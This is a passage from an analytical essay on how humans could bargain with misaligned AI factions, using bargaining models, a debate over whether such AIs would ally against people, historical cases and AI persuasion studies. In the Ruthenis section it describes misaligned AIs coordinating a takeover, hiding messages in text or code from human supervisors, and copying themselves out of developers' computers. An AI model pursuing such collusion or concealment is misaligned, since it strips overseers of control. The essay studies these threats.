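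*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more hopefully, drawing on nature, that powerful agents with divergent goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. But being ignored is safe for a party only if the other's activities do not harm it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AI systems held nearly all power and cared nothing for people, everyone would probably die as a by-product of industrial expansion. Even slight concern for humans could prevent this, as could payment from another powerful party to keep them alive.

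### Trading, taxing and stealing

Thompson gives a different reason for optimism: a faction that takes everything now leaves itself less to take later. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence that wants people's zinc can trade for it or steal it. The model has four versions, and humans do worse in each one than in the one before.

In the first version, human governments can still punish theft by fining the superintelligence or cutting its electricity and computing power. They will do so if the harm from the theft exceeds the cost of the punishment, in which case the superintelligence trades instead of stealing. Thompson accepts that some thefts would be too small to punish, much as societies tolerate some crime. A faction could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If punishment cost 5, it could take 4 each time, unless humans were willing to treat the series as one theft.

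In the second version, punishment no longer works, but humans can move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival superintelligence. The local one can steal everything, which drives people away, or skim a smaller amount each year. Write S for what it gets from stealing everything once, s for its yearly gain after people have left, T for its yearly gain from skimming, and δ for the value it puts on next year's gains relative to this year's. It skims if

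δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 12, T is 5 and s is 2, it skims as long as next year's gains are worth at least 70 percent as much as this year's. In the third version, people have nowhere to go, but robbery leaves them with little reason to produce. The same formula applies, and Thompson calls the smaller amount a tax.

In the last version, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care about next year. Humans can still protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, since it can't steal zinc they haven't produced. The superintelligence must then either ignore them or pay in advance. If trade is worth 5 to it and ignoring them is worth 3, it pays as long as it values later goods at least 60 percent as much as immediate ones. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish theft, cannot leave, and face an impatient superintelligence.

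The model supports less bargaining than this conclusion might suggest. In the second and third versions, the superintelligence never trades, because Thompson assumes that it gains more from robbing people than from buying zinc, even when few people remain. Humans survive, but they receive nothing for what they give up. Only paying in advance gets them better terms than the cost of seizure would allow, because their future output is harder to seize than a stock of zinc, an advantage that labour has over land.

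Thompson's game of paying in advance leaves out forced labour. In the game, the superintelligence can rob people who produce little, but it cannot make them produce more. Thompson discusses enslavement separately and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for enslaved people to keep them productive. But if coercion is possible, a faction would pay no more for future output than it would cost to force people to produce it.

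Other assumptions also favour humans. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less than the local superintelligence, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, so people who move are always better off. Thompson also assumes that humans act as one player. Producing only for subsistence protects them if everybody does it, but each producer might be tempted to make a little more and hope to sell it.

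The most important assumption is that the superintelligence still wants human output. Thompson defends it by comparative advantage, arguing that the superintelligence's computing power might be worth more designing spacecraft than making zinc. *AI rights for human safety*, a law article, also treats whether humans would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods as a key question.

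A faction might instead remove humans and replace them with better trading partners, such as robots or other AI systems. In the second and third versions, robbery cuts the faction's yearly gain from 5 to 2. If the faction could run the mines itself after taking them and earn 8 a year, robbery would raise its income, and it would never prefer the tax, however patient it was.

Patience would make a faction more dangerous to people, because it would be willing to spend more to remove them. A faction that values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's would value an extra 3 units a year, forever, at 60 units in total. It would spend up to that much to remove people who were paying it 5 units a year, if doing so gained it the extra 3. The cost of removing them would probably also fall as AI power grew.

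People have treated other species in this way. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924 as engines replaced them. There was always a wage at which employers could have kept every horse in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient superintelligence only briefly, and expects it to have little reason to steal. It might still cause harm, such as pollution, as a side effect, and Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop. But a faction that doesn't need people's work may still want their land. If it can also take everything else they own, it is unclear what people could use to pay it.

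## Playing rival AI factions against each other

A faction strong enough to take everything people own would have no reason to pay them, unless another faction wanted the same things. Each would then have a reason to outbid the other and to stop it from seizing those things. But the two could instead agree to divide everything between themselves and leave people with nothing.

### What a second bidder adds

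When only one faction wants the site from the earlier examples, which is worth 12 to it, the price is 6. Abreu and Manea work out the price when a seller has one item and can bargain with either of two patient buyers. If the item is worth a1 to the keener buyer and a2 to the other, the seller gets

max(a1/2, a2),

which is half of the higher value or all of the lower one, whichever is larger.

Suppose faction X values the site at 12. If faction Y also values it at 12, the price is 12 and humans get the whole surplus. If Y values it at 8, the price is 8. If Y values it at 4, the price is 6, the same as it would be without Y. So a rival raises the price only if it values the site more than half as much as the faction that values it most.

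This resembles the earlier rule about outside options, except that Y also bargains. Y can't hold out for a profit, because humans could go back to X, so it would pay nearly as much as the site is worth to it. Humans rarely have to carry out the threat to sell to Y. When X and Y value the site differently, the chance that Y gets the site falls to zero as the time between offers shrinks.

The formula assumes that what the parties do depends only on which buyers are still in the market. Abreu and Manea report that the price may be above or below this level if the parties can also react to how earlier talks went. A weak rival could also help the humans if the talks with X might collapse for good. After a collapse, the humans would split Y's 4 and get 2, so their disagreement payoff is 2, the surplus from a deal with X is 10, and the price rises from 6 to 7.

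When humans have several sites to sell, the order of sale matters. Suppose they own two sites, and three factions that want one site each value a site at 12, 10 and 8. Abreu and Manea show that a patient seller gets 18 in total. Humans can sell one site for 8 to the faction that values it least, which leaves the other two competing for the last site and pushes its price to 10. In a model by Ho and Lee (2019), which Abreu and Manea compare with their own, the seller sends a separate representative to each buyer and the representatives can't coordinate. They would get only 16 here, or 8 per site, which is the most that the faction left out would pay. Two owners who negotiated separately would probably do no better, which is a reason to let one bloc run both sales.

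Humans might also gain by withholding a site from sale. If three factions each value a site at 12 and humans sell them three sites, each pays 6, or 18 in total. If humans commit to selling only two, the factions compete and pay 12 each, or 24 in total. Abreu and Manea find that leaving out a single buyer is best, and here selling only one site would bring in 12. But after two sales, humans would be tempted to sell the third site for 6. If the factions expected this, none of them would pay more than 6.

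The model also assumes that no buyer cares who else buys, which is unlikely to hold for rivals. Suppose X and Y each value the site at 12 and would each lose 4 if the other got it. Each would then pay up to 16, and at that price the winner would be 4 worse off than if the site had never existed. Fear of a rival can therefore push the price above what the site is worth, and it gives both factions a motive to agree on who gets the site or to destroy it.

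### More groups than factions

Human groups may still need to organize when AI factions compete, because the groups may be competing with each other too. Suppose that each group owns one site, each faction wants one site, and each sale is worth 12. The table shows the groups' combined share of the gains under the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could arrive.

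| Human groups | Factions | Total if the groups bargain separately | Total if they form one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 15.6 | 15 |

With two groups and two factions, the sides are equal in number and the groups gain nothing by uniting. Adding a third group weakens the other two. If the groups and factions arrive in random order, a group adds 12 only when some faction is still without a site, which now has a 7 in 30 chance of happening. Each group therefore gets 2.8, or 8.4 for all three. If the three unite, their bloc is equally likely to arrive before both factions, between them or after both, adding 0, 12 or 24, so it gets 12 on average.

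In the last row, the factions are the crowded side, and the two groups lose 0.6 by uniting. Each group is scarce enough that two separate refusals are worth slightly more than one joint refusal. The owners of a few exceptional sites might be in this position, but most workers would not. The Shapley value also gives the crowded side a fairly large share, since spare groups get something even when they could undercut one another. If groups undercut one another more fiercely, their separate totals would be smaller and the case for a bloc stronger.

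### Making factions harder to coordinate

X and Y could avoid a bidding war by agreeing that only X will bid. The price of the site would fall from 12 to 6, and they would have 6 to share. Such agreements are vulnerable to cheating, and Snyder's 1998 theory explains why a large customer makes cheating more tempting.

Suppose two factions sell diagnostic services to hospitals and have agreed to charge the same high price and split every order equally. Each expects to earn 20 from the agreement in future, which it would lose by cheating. One hospital's order brings a profit of 6. A faction that secretly undercut the agreed price would win the whole order instead of half, but the extra 3 isn't worth losing 20. If ten hospitals place a single order with a profit of 60, cheating brings an extra 30 and the agreement collapses. To save it, the factions would have to lower the price of large orders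 until the profit on each was no more than 40. In Snyder's theory, suppliers therefore collude on a lower price for large buyers, which is consistent with the finding that large buyers get discounts only where suppliers compete.

The same reasoning should apply when factions are buying. A bloc that offered ten sites in one contract would give them a stronger temptation to cheat than ten owners who sold one after another. But cheating is profitable only if the cheater can win the deal before the other faction reacts. Factions that watched each other's offers and matched them within milliseconds would have little to gain by cheating.

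Buyers can also make suppliers compete harder by agreeing to buy from only one of them. Snyder attributes this idea to Dana (2004) and to Inderst and Shaffer (2007), who studied suppliers of somewhat different products. Suppose one hospital prefers X's system to Y's by 3 units, another prefers Y's by 3, and the systems cost nothing to supply. If the hospitals buy separately, each faction can charge 3 to the hospital that prefers its system, so the hospitals pay 6 in total. If they commit to buying one system for both, X's and Y's are equally good for the pair, and competition pushes the price close to zero. One hospital gets the system it likes less and loses 3, but together the hospitals are about 3 better off. This works only if they keep the commitment, because if each could choose its favourite system at the last moment, the factions would go back to charging 3.

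### A rival at the attacker's back

Rival factions won't bid more for something people control than they would spend to seize it, but their rivalry can raise that limit. A faction that sends machines and computing power against people has less left to defend itself, and it may reveal weapons that work only by surprise.

Suppose that seizing the site costs X 3 units of resources and gives Y a one-in-four chance to attack X and inflict a loss of 12. The expected loss is 3, so the cost of seizure rises to 6, and X is willing to pay 6. If Y's chance is three in four, the cost of seizure rises to 12. With two equal bidders, each unit of cost beyond 6 benefits humans until the cost reaches 12, whereas with only one bidder it did not raise the price. This works even if Y does not care about people, as long as it is ready to exploit X's weakness.

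Rivalry can also make a faction less patient. In the example of Thompson's model, the superintelligence skims from people only if it values next year's gains at no less than 70 percent of this year's. Otherwise, it robs them once. Suppose that it values next year's gains at 95 percent, but that each year there is a 30 percent chance that a rival will take over the territory. Next year's gains are then worth only about 67 percent of this year's, so it robs people immediately. Humans would therefore want the factions to be afraid of attacking first but fairly sure of keeping what they have.

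### The argument that factions would settle with each other

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that developers could set misaligned AI systems against one another, for instance by having each supervise the others and rewarding it for reporting them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that the systems would make deals with each other against human interests, even if they had no loyalty to one another.

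The argument rests on negotiating speed. Each round of talks lets those present protect their interests, so a party that attends only a few rounds tends to lose out. Ruthenis imagines a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonize. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection, and the nation takes the offer seriously. But the nations' diplomats meet many times before the tribe's next audience. One side hints at the offer to win an unrelated quarrel, which makes the other suspicious and the trap less useful. Eventually both know about the scheme, and the threatened nation makes a counter-offer that the tribe could not match even if it were present. The nations can also offer each other more than the tribe can, such as a trade treaty.

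The 12-unit example shows why speed could matter so much. Suppose that neither X nor Y would risk seizing the site alone, but that together they could seize it, losing 3 units in the process and sharing the remaining 9. Humans agree to sell the site to X for 8, which leaves X a gain of 4. Y, which would get nothing, proposes a joint seizure that gives X 6 and Y 3. Humans then offer Y the site for 7, which would give Y 5. X now has a reason to make Y a better offer. The bargaining could continue indefinitely, because under any division of the gains, some pair could do better by making its own deal. Humans and either faction can secure 12 together, and the two factions can secure 9, so satisfying every pair would take a total of 16.5, more than the site is worth. The outcome may therefore depend on who makes the last offer before somebody acts. Factions that could exchange a thousand offers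 while a union organized a vote would have a large advantage.

Ruthenis also sets out three more technical routes to an alliance, which he finds plausible but not necessary to the argument:

- Factions might cooperate without communicating at all. Ruthenis expects superintelligent systems to reason in increasingly similar ways, because each situation has a best action and better reasoning finds it more often. Each could then predict the others' choices from its own, and would know that if it decided to conspire, they would too. Humans reason differently, so they could neither make these predictions nor be part of the plan.
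- Factions might inspect each other's code. If they learned to specify their own goals exactly, they could build a successor system that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals and hand it all their resources. Humans who had failed to solve the alignment problem could not specify their own goals in this way or check whether the successor shared them.
- Factions might hide messages in ordinary text or code, which human supervisors would not notice.

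The prediction of silent cooperation seems the most doubtful. Two systems can reason equally well and still act differently because their circumstances differ. A faction with a secret military lead might correctly conclude that it should betray the others, while the others correctly conclude that they should cooperate. Ruthenis replies that if good reasoning led to betrayal, every faction would expect it from the others and none could cooperate, which would leave all of them worse off. This argument works when the factions are in similar positions, but it is weaker for a faction that would win by betraying the rest. In 2026, AI agents in a company's tests coordinated on a large scale without anyone asking them to, but they came from the same developer and were not rivals.

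### Offers that might split the factions

One commenter on Ruthenis's post replied that it rebutted the wrong argument. The commenter thought AI systems partly aligned with people would probably form a coalition around their shared concern for humanity, and the misaligned ones would form a counter-coalition out of necessity. The commenter compared the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Ruthenis accepted that the post had not addressed the strongest version of the optimistic argument.

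A partly aligned faction would help more the more it cares about humans and the more they stand to lose. In the example, Y can offer X up to 9 for a joint seizure. If X cares only about itself, humans can ask at most 3 for the site and still be sure of its cooperation. If X gives human gains a quarter of the weight it gives its own, humans can ask 4, because X would get 8 for itself and value their gain of 4 at 1, which together match Y's offer. At half weight, they can ask 6. Humans can ask for even more if seizure would also hurt them. If they would lose 12, X at quarter weight would count that as a loss of 3, and they could ask 8.

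A more detailed exchange followed when Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted a critique of *AI 2027* by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which misaligned AI takes over the world. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden wrote that several misaligned superintelligences could probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

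A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of three AI systems might do better by making a deal with humans than by splitting all future resources equally with the other two. Humans could offer it, say, 80 percent for defeating its rivals. A smaller offer might be enough, since 40 percent is also more than a third. But the rivals could raise their own offer, and the system would have to weigh its chance of winning the fight.

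Tom Davidson added that a single faction that sided with humans could inform on all the others. A large conspiracy would be especially vulnerable to this. If each faction had a 10 percent chance of informing, the chance that none did would be 73 percent with three factions but 35 percent with ten. These figures hold only if the factions decide independently. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that even hundreds of AI companies would be training their systems with similar methods and data. If the factions thought alike, they might all inform or all stay silent, and adding more factions would give humans little extra protection.

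An informer also has to be believed. Finnveden argued that beyond some level of AI capability, people would probably be unable to judge which factions were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. A misaligned faction could then accuse an aligned one to get rid of it. Davidson thought there might still be evidence people could understand, such as a system's failed attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers.

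Davidson also thought that humans might be able to make more credible promises than AI systems, because humans have legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AI systems planning a takeover would be preparing to lie and break the law, so they would have little reason to trust one another. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. Finnveden answered that factions would not need to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Humans could try the same, but Finnveden doubted that a few individuals could do it without a government, because they could not give a faction legal rights that others were unlikely to reverse.

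They also disagreed about how much people would be willing to give. Davidson noted that a faction might be satisfied with a modest amount if extra resources mattered less and less to it, and that only a few people would need to agree to give it. Finnveden replied that the chance of humans offering a large share of future resources was below 50 percent, even if the offer would prevent a takeover.

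Ruthenis, who joined the exchange, raised the most serious problem, which is that unaugmented people could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor verify that it meant to comply, so it would betray them once they were no longer useful. Davidson's argument about courts does little to answer this, because courts make human promises more credible to a faction but don't make the faction's promises more credible to humans. A rival faction could do more, because X would have some reason to keep humans on its side as long as Y could threaten it. Humans who helped X destroy Y would lose that protection, so they might do better to sell X enough help to survive but not enough to win.

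### Three historical tests

Ruthenis cites rival colonizers as an example of enemies who cooperated to exploit weaker peoples. A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that colonizers had mostly competed, and that some Native American nations fared much better than others, probably in part because of which colonizers they allied with. Each view fits some historical cases.

The Iroquois Confederacy, a league of nations in what is now New York State, lay between French Canada and the British colonies. In 1701 it made peace with the French and promised to stay neutral in their wars with the English, and that same summer it renewed its alliance with the English. For more than half a century, both empires gave the Iroquois gifts and competed for their trade and goodwill. The Iroquois were never completely neutral, since the Mohawks often sided with the British. The empires also sometimes negotiated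 about the Iroquois without including them. In a 1713 treaty, France accepted a description of them as British subjects, but this changed little while the French still wanted their friendship.

The arrangement ended when the British defeated the French. In 1759, with the British already winning, Iroquois warriors joined their attack on the French fort at Niagara, and Canada surrendered the next year. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut the customary gifts and restricted sales of gunpowder. France gave up its claims in the region in 1763 without consulting the people who lived there. Many Native nations, joined by some of the Senecas, an Iroquois people, then went to war with Britain, and the British afterwards restored some of the gifts. Without the French to turn to, the Iroquois and their neighbours could still get better terms by making the region harder for Britain to control.

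In the Cold War, neither superpower eliminated the other for more than forty years, and states that joined neither side could deal with both. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped India build a large steelworks. When the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt eventually got Soviet finance instead. Egypt also nationalized the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. Both superpowers opposed the invasion, and American financial pressure did much to make Britain withdraw. Egypt could not have put nearly as much pressure on the invaders alone, although the United States was their ally and not their rival.

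Non-aligned states did not always benefit from the rivalry. The superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola and elsewhere, and local people bore most of the losses. The superpowers could also cooperate when it suited both. They jointly drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let them keep nuclear weapons and asked most other countries not to acquire them. India refused to sign it.

The Berlin Conference supports Ruthenis's view most strongly. From November 1884 to February 1885, representatives of fourteen states, nearly all of them European, agreed on rules for trade and territorial claims in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Before the conference, some African leaders had more than one possible partner. In July 1884, leaders of the Duala people in Cameroon signed a treaty with Germany only days before a British consul arrived hoping to sign one. The conference drew few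 borders, but it required a state that claimed new territory on the coast to notify the others. Over the following years, European governments settled most of their competing claims through treaties with one another. After that, a ruler who refused one power often had no other to turn to.

Rapid communication between the rivals does not seem to explain the difference between these cases. French and British diplomats could talk to each other more easily than to the Iroquois, and the superpowers had a direct line between their capitals from 1963, yet both pairs went on competing. The difficulty of taking territory by force seems to have mattered more. By the 1880s, European armies could conquer much of Africa easily, so governments had less reason to bargain for African cooperation and more to gain by dividing the land without fighting each other. The Cold War superpowers risked nuclear war.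 But the gap in speed between AI factions and humans could be much wider than in any of these cases, so the comparison can't rule out that speed would matter more for AI factions.

Ethiopia was the main African exception. Its emperor, Menelik II, bought modern weapons from both France and Italy, which were rivals in the region. When Italy tried to turn a treaty of friendship into control over the country, his army defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896, and Ethiopia remained independent for another forty years.

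## Holding a human bloc together

The examples so far have treated a bloc as a single party, but its members have their own interests. A member can leave the organizing to others and still share the proceeds, or sell to a faction while the others hold out.

### Free riders and separate deals

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Suppose ten people own equal shares of something a faction wants, and would together get a price of 3 for it if they negotiated unprepared. Each 0.1 that one of them spends on lawyers or a strike fund raises the price by 0.3, so if all ten spend 0.1, the price rises to 6. But each contributor gets back only 0.03 of the 0.3 their own spending adds, so each does better by leaving the spending to the others, which is known as the free-rider problem. If only two people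 owned everything, each would get back 0.15 for every 0.1 they spent and would have a reason to contribute.

Olson concluded that small groups can often organize on their own, while large ones usually have to compel their members or offer them something that outsiders can't have. Many American unions made membership a condition of the job, and the American Medical Association offered doctors its journal and help with malpractice suits. Olson also thought that in small groups the member with the most at stake tends to contribute more than its share, because it gains enough to make acting worthwhile even if nobody else does.

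A faction can exploit the members' separate interests more directly. Suppose the ten have agreed on a price of 6, or 0.6 each, and the faction offers 0.7 to anyone who sells alone. If the faction needs only one holder, and any one will do, it breaks the bloc for 0.7 and the other nine get nothing. If it needs eight, it pays 5.6, which is less than 6. Paying the bloc is cheaper only if the faction needs at least nine holders, which would cost at least 6.3.

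| Holders the faction needs | Total for the ten if they bargain separately (Shapley value) | Total if the bloc holds | Cost of enough defectors at 0.7 each | Fine that would deter any defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 6 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 6 | 5.6 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 9.8 | 6 | 6.3 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

The holders gain from uniting only when the faction needs five or fewer of them, and in all of those cases the faction can buy enough defectors for much less than 6. Interchangeable people gain the most from a bloc, but one or two defectors are enough to break it. The hardest blocs to split are those whose members would have done better bargaining separately.

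The faction could also pay well above 0.7. If it needs only one holder, any payment below 6 saves it money, so the bloc would have to fine a defector 5.4 to be sure that no one defects. That is nine times what a loyal member earns, and few people could afford to deposit that much in advance.

Or it might pay much less than 0.7. A holder who expects somebody else to sell also expects to be left with nothing, so they might accept 0.1. This could work even on a faction's ninth holder, since anyone who thought the other nine were about to sell would want to sell too. Each member can be certain that nobody will make a deal without them only when the faction needs all ten. Rumours of defection could therefore do as much damage as bribes.

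Real groups often hold together better than this arithmetic implies. Strikers live among people who would remember who went back to work. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described farmers and fishers who had managed shared water and fishing grounds for generations, in some cases for centuries. They watched one another, punishing first offences lightly and later ones more heavily. But they were mostly neighbours who expected to deal with each other for the rest of their lives. Ten million people who sell their labour through an app would find it harder to notice a defector, let alone shame one.

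### How a bloc makes decisions

A bloc's voting rules affect what the other side offers it. In the study by Konrad and Cusack described earlier, a joint veto lowered the seller's price, because the seller would lose both sales if either country refused. In an earlier version, *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* (2013), they also considered a closer union in which the two countries tell each other what the deal is worth to them and split the gains equally.

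When the two valuations are unrelated, their formulas give these results:

| How the two countries decide | Price asked of each | Expected gain for each country | Expected gain for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Together, each with a veto | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.30 |
| Together, sharing information and gains | 0.41 | 0.137 | 0.54 |

The veto is best for the countries, but it blocks many deals that one country wanted and the other didn't. If the countries can compensate each other, some of those deals go through, and the seller benefits more than they do. A faction in the seller's position would therefore have reason to welcome a bloc whose members shared their gains and to oppose one that gave every member a veto.

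The countries gain only because the seller is unsure what they would pay. Konrad and Cusack show this with an extreme case in which one country's valuation is high exactly when the other's is low, so the two always add up to 1. If the countries share their gains, the seller asks for 1 and takes everything. A faction that was good at predicting people might be able to do the same to almost any bloc, if it could respond to the bloc's decision with a final offer.

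Yoo and Sethi, in *Group Bargaining*, modelled groups that bargain with each other and also bargain internally over who gets what. They found that a group's size does not affect its total gain. A stricter requirement for ratifying the deal raises the total and spreads it more evenly, while handing the negotiation to delegates lowers the total and makes the shares less equal. A larger committee of delegates reduces the inequality.

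A ratification rule could have this effect. Suppose each of the ten holders votes for any deal that gives them at least 0.6. If six votes are enough, the faction can give six people 3.6 in total and leave the other four with nothing. If the rule requires nine votes, it has to give nine people 5.4 in total. If a lone delegate has full authority, the faction needs to satisfy, bribe or deceive only one person.

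A delegate can reply within minutes, which helps a bloc that faces much faster negotiators, but Yoo and Sethi's result implies that this speed has a drawback for the bloc. The bloc could let delegates negotiate and have members vote on the final deal, as many unions do, but the vote would still take time.

Unanimity also helps a faction that wants delay, for instance because its own generators will be ready in four months. The faction can block a deal by buying just one member's vote. No voting rule on joint offers stops members from making separate sales.

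### OPEC's quotas

As Colgan explains in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries decides by consensus, which in effect gives each member a veto, but its members have routinely exceeded their production quotas. From 1982, when it began assigning quotas, until 2009, its members together produced more than their quotas 96 percent of the time. All but two of them exceeded their own quotas more than 80 percent of the time. The nine principal members overproduced by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which is more than Libya's entire output in 2009.

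Colgan also found that countries' oil output grew at almost the same rate in the five years before they joined OPEC as in the five years after. Members did not produce significantly less than similar non-members either. Colgan concludes that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members pump, that it sets easy goals and misses them anyway, and that governments value membership mostly for prestige. OPEC members do tend to host more foreign ambassadors.

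A commentary by the Council on Foreign Relations objected that a lack of statistical significance doesn't show a lack of influence, only that Colgan could not be at least 90 percent sure that membership mattered. The commentary also suggested that OPEC could affect output indirectly, through a country's attitude to investment, which Colgan's methods would miss. These objections don't affect the cheating figures, but they make it harder to say how much oil the members would have pumped without quotas.

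The group has occasionally managed a large joint cut. Semafor's *The UAE's OPEC exit is no surprise* (2026), an opinion article, notes that producers cut output by nearly 10 million barrels a day within weeks when prices collapsed in 2020. It adds that Saudi Arabia has repeatedly taken the largest share of voluntary cuts to offset members such as Iraq that exceed their quotas. Olson's account of small groups would predict this.

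In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it was leaving OPEC. Its energy minister said that it had not raised the decision with any other country, according to Reuters' *UAE leaves OPEC and OPEC+ in major blow to global oil* (2026). Semafor traces the decision to a dispute over quotas that began years earlier. In 2021 OPEC was still calculating the country's share from its 2018 output, although the country had since spent billions of dollars on new capacity. A higher baseline of 3.5 million barrels a day in 2024 didn't end the dispute, because the state oil company could by then pump far more. It has since raised its capacity to 4.85 million. Qatar, Ecuador and Angola had already left, Angola after a dispute over about 70,000 barrels a day.

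MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that the UAE produced 3.9 million barrels a day in September, 470,000 more than its May quota would have been. The state oil company disputes the data. The war with Iran disrupted exports across the region, and most of the UAE's neighbours pumped less than their quotas, so it is too early to tell how the exit has affected the others' prices.

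A member whose capacity grows faster than its quota has more and more reason to leave, and a faction could create this situation on purpose. It could help one country in an alliance of electricity suppliers build new power plants, then wait for that country to decide its quota is too low to accept. The faction could also offer the country protection. Reuters described the Emirates' exit as a win for President Trump, who had linked American military support for the Gulf with oil prices, but it didn't say that this link caused the exit.

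### Dividing people by persuasion

A faction might not have to pay defectors at all if it could convince people that the bloc was pointless. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled a conflict between people who want to keep AI from replacing workers and a movement, led by AI companies, that wants to deploy it without restriction. Each side has a total strength, which it splits evenly among its parts. The parts fight one battle at a time along a line, and the front moves one step after each battle. A side loses when the front has passed through all of its parts. If the human side has m parts, the other side has n parts and s times the strength, the human side wins a battle with probability

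p = 1 / (1 + sm/n).

If the other side is united and twice as strong, a united human side has a 1/3 chance of winning. That chance falls to 24 percent if the humans split into two parts and to about 12 percent if they split into four. If the other side split into four parts and the humans stayed united, the humans' chance would rise to 52 percent.

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best against a sufficiently strong opponent. Against a weak one it may not be, because in their model a divided side has more ground to lose before it is beaten. If the opponent had only a quarter of the humans' strength, humans split into two parts would win 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if they were united. This advantage seems to be mostly an artefact of the model's battle line, since splitting a strike or a boycott doesn't add a line of defence.

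In the model, uniting costs each member an amount c at once, a victory pays b in every later period, and any member can veto the union. In the example with the stronger side, moving from two parts to one raises the chance of winning by 2/21. A member therefore agrees only if all the future benefits, discounted to the present, are worth at least 10.5 times the cost. Park and Tegmark derive five reasons why a member might refuse:

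- Myopia, or caring too little about the future.
- Naivety, or underestimating what the other side's victory would cost.
- Collaborationism, or expecting to benefit from that victory.
- Defeatism, or believing that the other side is too strong for unity to matter.
- Complacency, or believing that it is too weak to be dangerous.

The last two have opposite effects, which would suit a faction that could tell different people different things. Someone who thought the other side was a hundred times stronger than the humans would see almost no point in uniting, since the benefits would have to be about 200 times the cost. Someone who thought it was much weaker would see no need to unite, so both could end up staying out.

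The evidence for the model is thin. Park and Tegmark list statements by AI executives and investors that would encourage each weakness, but accept that these don't prove an intention to divide anyone. Their business example is Keep America Beautiful, a charity created by the packaging industry and its associates, including Coca-Cola. Its advertisements presented litter as a matter of personal behaviour, and Park and Tegmark argue that this separated people who wanted to clean up from people who wanted less packaging. They chose their cases to illustrate the idea, so the cases can't show how often division works. Their model also leaves out free riding, because the union forms only if everybody joins and contributes. It explains why people refuse to join better than why members defect later.

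Experiments can partly test whether an AI could talk people out of a commitment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

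The researchers attribute this advantage mostly to volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had studied and practised against the system that beat them.

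The AI systems could also persuade people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, compared with 6.6 percent for talking to professional canvassers.

These effects faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is only partly reassuring for a bloc, because persuasion only has to last until a member votes in a strike ballot or signs a separate deal that can't be undone.

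The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were paid volunteers with nothing personal at stake, and their conversation partners were strangers. Persuading a miner to abandon a strike that her family and friends support would surely be harder. But a faction that needed to persuade only one of ten holders would have ten chances. If each conversation independently had a 10 percent chance of success, the faction would persuade at least one holder 65 percent of the time. If it needed nine of the ten, its chance would be practically zero.

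Given the finding about speed, a bloc could defend itself by agreeing that members will deal with factions only through representatives, or only in short messages with a pause before each reply. American labour law already bars employers from negotiating directly with workers whom a union represents. If a faction ignored such a rule, members would have to refuse the conversations themselves.

A bloc could also use AI systems to keep its members informed and loyal. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI might help small campaigns compete with richer rivals, but that whoever builds the systems can decide which positions they argue for. A union would therefore be unwise to rely on a system that belonged to the faction it was bargaining with.

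### Writers and actors

Bargaining with companies that build or use AI is the closest available test of how well people would hold together. Humans run these companies, which are bound by law, so a bloc that succeeds against them might still fail against a faction that the law does not deter.

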